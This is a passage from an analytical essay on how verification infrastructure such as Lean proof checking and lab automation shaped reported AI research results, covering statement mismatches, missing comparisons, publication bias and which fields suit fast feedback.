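Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry's claims, objects in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders don't know how the model works. He asks whether Lean only verified finished proofs or the model went back and forth with it. He also suggests that the system might be an effective use of Lean and artificial training data, with no general ability outside mathematics. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so his question remains open for most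 of them. If Lean supplied the reward during training, infrastructure contributed a great deal even where no checker ran during the search.

A single prompt was enough for most of the published results, but OpenAI used more elaborate methods for some of the hardest. Leech and colleagues note that the Navier–Stokes work used 10,000 agents and that one of the most important October results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from the standard procedure.

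### What the checker leaves to people

Lean checks that the code proves the statement written in it, which may differ from the statement in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. A version of Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 makes this version false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though nobody could prove it.

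For about 38 of the 290 October theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, anyone who counted a paper as checked because it had working Lean code would be wrong about 13% of the time. This is like accepting a forecasting experiment that runs correctly but tests a different method from the one assigned.

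An expert can easily compare the statements when Mathlib contains all the definitions, but the comparison is much harder when it doesn't. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. An error in those lines could change what the statement means. Better models can write the definitions, but someone still has to confirm that the definitions mean what mathematicians intend. Avigad and colleagues support a large effort to formalise mathematics but warn that a rushed one could do lasting damage.

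### Missing comparison groups

Mandal and colleagues compared several models and two harness designs on the same tasks, but the other reports make no such comparison. Nobody ran GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory without the Pydantic check, or replaced GPT-5 with a weaker model or a conventional optimiser. Testing an optimiser would have been especially useful, because choosing amounts of known ingredients resembles the hyperparameter task on which classical methods beat most language models. OpenAI hasn't published its model's results on the same problems with and without Lean. Even the Camyla study, which couldn't separate the workbench from the rest of the system, gave rival systems the same tasks.

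Successes are also more likely to be published than failures. Suppose 20 laboratories each connect an agent to their robots, and each has a 10% chance of a result worth announcing. The chance that at least one announces a success is then 88%, even though the typical project fails. Readers who see only the announcement will overestimate both the model and the interface. Goodfire's post has this problem, since it describes several impressive experiments but doesn't include the number the agents attempted.

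The October release is better in this respect because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it tried. Readers can use that number to estimate a success rate, but not to determine what caused the successes.

### Which fields suit a workbench

*AutoResearch AI*, a survey from May 2026, finds that autonomous research is most credible where its products are "structured, executable, and rapidly verifiable", and less credible where claims depend on physical experiments, slow validation, mixed kinds of evidence or ethical constraints. The same differences affect how much a workbench can do. A workbench works best when feedback is fast and takes few resources, when the agent can see what is happening before the final result, and when the agent can undo a bad step.

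| Field | When feedback arrives | What the agent can see on the way | Undoing a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | When the code compiles | What remains to be proved | Delete the step |
| Training a small model (autoresearch) | After five minutes | The training log | Restore the earlier file |
| Cell-free protein synthesis | After about a day | Very little during incubation | The ingredients are lost |
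| Atomic force microscopy | After each scan | Images of the surface | Damage may be permanent |
| Clinical research | Often after years | Partial results from patients | Harm may be permanent |

Fast feedback matters because a workbench's builders can't anticipate every error. An agent that learns of a mistake within minutes can correct it, but GPT-5 had only six rounds in six months. When intermediate states are visible, the workbench can show the agent which step failed, whereas a low protein yield at the end of a day could have many causes. If actions are reversible, the workbench can let the agent experiment and catch mistakes afterwards.

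Engineers can partly create these conditions. Ginkgo couldn't make the reactions much faster, but each well held only 20 microlitres and the robots tested thousands of recipes per round, so a bad recipe wasted little material and only a small part of a round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of the life sciences is the time and money each round of experiments takes. If that's right, faster experiments could help more than a better model or a better agent interface.

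These conditions support the case for model capability as well as the case for infrastructure. Where a computer can check results quickly and cheaply, developers can also use the checks to train models, so models are likely to improve fastest in the fields where workbenches are easiest to build. Mathematics may be one such field. In slower fields, developers have less automatic feedback for training, and an agent can't make up for unreliability by trying many times. A check before each action is harder to build there, because it has to encode what experts know about the material and the instrument, but each error it prevents saves more.
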